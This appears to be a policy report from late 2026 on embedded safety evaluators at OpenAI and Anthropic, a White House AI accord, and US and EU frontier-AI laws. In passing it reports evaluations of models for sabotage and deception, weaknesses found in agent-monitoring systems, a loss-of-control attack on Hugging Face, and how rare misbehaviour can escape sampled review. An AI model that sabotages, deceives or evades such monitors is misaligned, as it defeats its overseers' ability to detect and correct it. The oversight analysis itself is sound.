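OpenAI may withhold unfavourable evidence, as press accounts say, but only if it has another reason, such as protecting a trade secret. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI agreed not to hold data back from Apollo merely because it could be unfavourable. Apollo's own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, sets the same limit on redactions.

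Much of the most embarrassing evidence will also be confidential, though, and outsiders will not know whether OpenAI redacted it mainly to protect confidentiality or to avoid embarrassment. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is therefore more useful to readers than the promise about motives. If Apollo writes that a conclusion depends mostly on evidence it can't show, readers can decide how much to rely on Apollo's judgement.

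### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has not given evaluators what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators until it dismissed him in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

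Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and the staff they speak to, and that it gave each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But some of the article's evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

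Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, considers all four assessors good choices and is glad the programme exists, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's commitment.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances, wrote that the assessors get "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

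Even if that is true, it may still fall short of what an employee has. OpenAI's announcement offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". A new recruit doesn't need an approved list to talk to a colleague, and presumably has Slack from the first day. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had no standards either and gave METR much broader access a month earlier. That access is considerably closer to an employee's, though not quite equal to it, since many Anthropic researchers must know the model architecture, which METR can't see.

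OpenAI could still fulfil its original promise after the pilot. The next agreements will show whether it meant the programme as a first step, as Apollo hopes, or as a substitute for that promise.

### What evaluators have found and published

METR's most critical published review concerns Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company based its section on the danger of AI automating AI research partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. In March, METR (2026) had been more positive about Anthropic's report on whether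 Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, finding that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly.

In the autumn, METR examined the speed of research at Anthropic, using interviews with the company's researchers and internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but it warned that development could speed up further.

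Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might not have reached the same view as METR.

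Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers make faster progress, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to hide a technique, but only someone who had seen the evidence could say whether it justified hiding so much.

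Still, outsiders now have an estimate from a group that takes no money from Anthropic, where they previously had only Anthropic's. Anthropic allowed the report to come out two weeks before its IPO, but that doesn't prove much about its willingness to publish bad news, because investors may like to hear that a company is developing its products twice as fast. The May review is better evidence of that willingness, because no company wants an evaluator to find its risk report inadequate.

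According to McCandlish, this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR and Reuters report that the earlier exercises at both companies found weaknesses in the systems that monitor their AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI are still to come, though Apollo Research's *Scheming research* already lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

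### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have all signed the White House accord, pledging to use independent auditors or evaluators. A company could apparently keep that pledge by letting outsiders test a finished model from their own offices. Amodei and Altman promised more, but only for their own companies.

Google and Meta have some experience sharing secrets with evaluators. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, both took part in METR's early 2026 exercise and shared their most capable internal models with METR. METR also says it has tried out risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta. It credits xAI only with providing access and free use of models, and xAI was not one of the four companies in the 2026 exercise.

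METR designed that exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Repeating it would help the public compare developers. But evaluators who visit only occasionally see mostly what the company has prepared for them, and they would have a better chance of noticing other things if they were there every day.

### What an evaluator without a veto can check

Embedded evaluators can check a claim about past conduct or a present system much better than they can secure a promise.

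| Assurance | What an embedded evaluator could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor every dangerous test" | Compare the list of tests with the monitoring records | Whether the list is complete |
| "Our model does not work against us" | Search training records and run new tests | Whether rare or well-hidden cases escaped notice |
| "We have fixed the fault" | Attack the repaired system again | Whether a similar fault exists elsewhere |
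| "We will delay a dangerous model" | Report the test results and whether the company waited | Whether the company will wait next time |

Rare misbehaviour is hard to find even with complete records. Suppose a model misbehaves in one training exercise out of every 10,000. An evaluator who reads 3,000 exercises chosen at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one case. Reading 30,000 would raise the chance to 95%, but a team of six can't read that much, so it would have to give most of the work to AI agents. If the agents recognised only half of the cases they read, the chance would fall to 78%. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones.

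These figures also depend on the developer handing over everything. METR has acknowledged that its review methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Longer stays and wider access make deception harder, because a company would have to keep its story consistent across many files and employees. The restrictions on contact at OpenAI remove some of that protection.

Even an evaluator who discovers a serious danger can't stop a release. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only advise Anthropic, publish its findings or leave. It could carry out a threat to leave only once, because leaving would end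 its access to the company.

Publication may come too late to help. If an evaluator found a danger a week before a launch, and the company had 30 days to respond before the report came out, customers would have been using the model for about three weeks by the time they could read about it. An agreement could let the evaluator announce an unresolved concern at once and give the details later. A developer that agreed to delay the launch until the evaluator withdrew the concern would give much stronger evidence of care, because it could lose sales every time the two disagreed.

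Embedded evaluators could only partly check whether Anthropic was keeping its conditional promise to delay. METR might be able to see whether one of the company's models had become "highly capable". The promise also depends on rivals' models and safeguards. METR may know something about these from its work at OpenAI, but it can't pass on what it has learned there in confidence.

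## The White House accord of 2026 and the laws that bind developers

The agreements on embedded evaluators cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a larger group of companies had made a looser promise to let outsiders check their work. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. By then, California and the European Union had binding rules for some of these companies, and New York and Illinois had passed their own laws.

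### The accord clause by clause

The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should have:

1. robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
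2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the internal and external reports

The clause on internal controls is the most definite because it covers hacking, which a victim like Hugging Face can report even if the developer doesn't. But the accord doesn't define "robust", so after another attack a company could say that its controls were robust and the model got past them anyway. The clause on the internal team resembles the 2023 promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection showed they had kept.

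An outside auditor has to assess whether the controls work as the company intended, but controls can work as intended and still be too weak. If a company plans to review 1% of its agents' sessions and does so, an auditor could truthfully approve the control even though nobody looks at the other 99%. The company also chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

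The board committee's power depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a safety committee that can halt a release, but the accord doesn't require any company to let its committee do so.

The companies don't have to publish anything. A committee could read a damning report, decide that the problem was tolerable and tell nobody. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023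 and 2024 pledges.

### Arguments for and against the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a voluntary commitment is flexible enough to keep up with AI's rapid changes, while laws written in advance tend to be too prescriptive. It also argues that a record of audits would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. This gives the accord more force than its wording suggests, because a judge in a lawsuit can usually order a company to hand over an auditor's report. A developer that ignored a warning would therefore run a real legal risk, which also gives developers a reason to hire auditors who write as little as possible.

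Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who have no government licence. The experiment in Gujarat is evidence against this, because auditors there reported much more pollution when factories could no longer choose them.

Cato also suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises. That could work for plain facts, such as whether a company has an outside auditor, but "robust" is probably too vague to enforce. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that the agency would act independently. She said its current chair leaves such decisions to Trump, so people should take its inquiry into AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", according to an ABC report copied in Formosa Deportiva. Khan is a critic of the administration, but Trump's own remarks on the day of the signing lend her doubts some support. In NEPM's *Trump says top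 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he says he is already seeing "tremendous self-policing".

Cato worries about nearly the opposite. The accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short, so officials could punish one company harshly and ignore another. Both concerns may be right, since an agency that takes orders from the president could be lenient with his friends and severe with his opponents.

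Khan objects mainly to the record of self-regulation by big technology companies, which she calls "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compares the accord to social media companies' offers to police themselves a decade ago. The comparison is fair about motives, but the outside auditor could make a difference at a company like xAI, which has shared less with evaluators than its rivals. The accord does nothing about the race between developers, though Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told NEPM that reducing the risks would take a change in that race, along with legal liability and regulation.

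AI Central's more specific criticism is that the companies had spent September asking for stricter rules than the ones they signed. Amodei, for instance, had called for evaluators inside every laboratory. He may have meant it and still signed a weaker document, because six rivals and a president hostile to regulation could probably agree only on something weak. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

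### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in embedded evaluators, but before the accord, both had promised to do so, and they would probably have done it anyway. OpenAI linked its programme to the accord, so outsiders can at least compare the programme with the third clause.

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced anything comparable by early December. Ten weeks is not long to negotiate an audit, and some of them may have hired auditors without saying so. The accord allows that, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a company that is complying quietly from one that has done nothing. The six companies also promised to meet and agree on standards, but do not appear to have published any.

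### The binding rules compared

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Two more California laws concern the auditors. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026. A dash marks a detail left out of the comparison.

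| Rule | Main duties | Outside audit | Highest penalty | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Create a framework for outside assessments and a register of AI auditors | Available to companies that want one | — | January 2027, by default | — |
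| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety and transparency duties for frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | — | Audits from 2028 | — |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
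| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Similar to SB 53, with federal minimum requirements | Every year for large developers; continuous for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Not law | US attorney general and participating states |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

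SB 53's reporting duty has a large gap, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered that attack, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists loss of control without mentioning injury.

From 2028, Illinois will also require developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which a voluntary pledge could not do. California's two new laws cover the auditors themselves. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, while SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Neither seems to oblige developers to hire an auditor. AI auditors also still lack standards for audits. An earlier version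 of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The EU has the broadest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act and show how. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

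The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the fine would hardly affect a decision about a launch. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth, which is $1.2 billion for a company with annual sales of $40 billion. Even that is small compared with the fine needed in the two-company example, where only one worth more than a quarter of the market kept both companies careful. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose the sales it had hurried to make.

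### The federal bill on independent audits

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large developer, one that spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. A very large one, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

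The verification organisation would judge whether the precautions were good enough, which isn't part of the auditors' job under the accord. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

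The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Any renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge an order at a hearing where the government would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would partly answer Cato's worry about arbitrary punishment.

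Developers would still choose their verification organisation. The organisation could lose its licence for writing a dishonest report, but the same threat didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest when nobody rechecked their work, and the summary of the bill doesn't mention routine rechecks. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the organisations are independent of the industry.

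### Attempts to override state law

The companies' stated preference for one national rule has become linked to attempts to remove state rules before a national one exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026.

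The White House also directly opposed at least one state bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. In February it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

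In Congress, the proposed overrides have become narrower in some places and wider in others:

| Proposal | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a draft of June 2026 | States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | States could not add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
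| Senate draft, September | Federal law would override state AI laws, while Washington gained the power to block unsafe models |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline of 19 November | State laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on the Senate negotiations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by the start of December and that she may go ahead without him. The full text of her new version had not appeared by late November.

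An override does the public little harm if the federal law is stronger than the state laws it replaces. But if the federal law falls behind, states will not be allowed to fill the gap. At a debate in December, Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules burden small companies most and could drive some services out of a state. This complaint is reasonable for rules on age checks or chatbots, which thousands of companies would have to follow. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, since the state versions resemble one another and apply mainly to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

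No federal law looks imminent. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the leading proposals include independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but that lawmakers have not agreed on whether to override the states. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, if every Democrat voted for the bill.

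### What each company has supported and opposed

All the large developers say they favour some regulation. A company gives up nothing by saying so while no particular bill is close to passing, so its record on actual bills is better evidence. The most useful comparison is California's SB 1047 of 2024. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required safety plans and annual outside audits for the most expensive models.

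OpenAI has the widest gap between its general statements and its record. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state law if they had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code. By September 2026 it had reversed its opposition to California's safety bills, according to AI Central, and was calling for binding federal rules. OpenAI has been fairly consistent in preferring federal rules, but for most of that time none were in prospect, so this preference also left it largely unregulated.

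Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord for the company, also gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, and it supports a single national framework in place of state laws. Its first prominent target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and it planned to spend many millions on advertisements against his campaign for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't establish OpenAI's policy, but he was helping to pay for a campaign against a safety law's author while OpenAI said it wanted safety laws.

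Anthropic has supported more of the bills. It wouldn't back SB 1047 at first, and asked California to drop the power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made several of the changes it wanted, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature had passed it, saying that it preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, so endorsing it committed the company to little new. The donation is better evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, although rules that burden every developer would suit a company with its cash, and the candidates it helps to elect may favour it in return.

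Meta has opposed such rules more openly. It objected to SB 1047, fearing that developers would stop releasing open models, and refused to sign the EU's code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It has also put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for state elections, arguing that a patchwork of state rules threatens American innovation. This conduct is consistent with its stated objections to those laws, but harder to reconcile with the enthusiasm Zuckerberg expressed for audits when he was at the White House.

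Google opposed SB 1047 too, but it signed the EU's code while warning that European rules could slow AI development there. In May 2026, CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. A company can oppose a bill through a trade group without putting its own name on the letter, so Google has probably resisted regulation more than its public record shows.

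xAI's record depends largely on Musk. He supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, saying that AI was a potential risk to the public. His company signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code, because it thought other parts would harm innovation, and later sued California over a law on training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mainly to help Trump, but AI regulation was at most a small part of his reasons.

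### Objections to mandatory oversight

Governments may not have enough experts to judge frontier models, because AI companies can pay far more. This is a serious objection, since the small FAA office that supervised Boeing missed important changes. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verification organisations, which could offer competitive pay as the nuclear industry's institute did. But the government would still need enough staff to license those organisations and notice bad work. A shortage of experts is also an argument against relying on the accord alone, since the public has even fewer of them.

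Rules also go out of date. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by letting a developer update its framework, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the details to officials. According to Trahan's summary, however, officials could only raise the bill's size thresholds, which are more likely to become too high than too low. If better methods halved the computing needed for a dangerous ability every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ by 2029. That is well below the bill's limit, though still above the EU's limit of 10²⁵. Legislators could easily add a power to lower the threshold.

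Some critics fear that audits will create false comfort, and the accord's audits are a good example. Cato writes that they would assure the public that laboratories were following "the highest standards of care", but an auditor who checks a company against its own plans can't establish that. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same problem. Many developers' safety frameworks are weak, and a company could fully comply with a weak one. An audit report can reduce this danger by stating what the auditor checked and what they couldn't check, as METR has begun to do. Officials should also be free to act against a company that has passed its audit.

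The companies could capture the rules. AI Central argues that the accord's signatories described what they already did and then suggested turning it into law, which would burden smaller competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar accusation about the signatories' safety campaign. Small companies do have a grievance, because in August the White House agreed a voluntary framework with the biggest developers but didn't publish it, and smaller laboratories complained (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). But capture is a bigger risk when six companies set standards at private meetings than when officials have to publish a draft rule and take comments on it. The spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would also exempt start-ups from the audits.

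The last objection is that oversight would help rivals abroad, mainly in China. Trump told the September meeting that the race would have a winner and no "second place". Much oversight would cost too little to affect such a race. If an outside assessment cost $30 million a year, a company that spent $10 billion on AI over three years would spend 0.9% of that on assessments. Delay is a more serious problem. A 45-day suspension could use up more than a third of the lead that Mozilla estimated for closed American models over open-weight ones. But the FRONTIER Act would allow a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk, when a government would presumably want to stop the model anyway. Careless developers can also help their rivals, because a foreign company that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the work without paying for it. Both the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules require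 developers to protect the weights.
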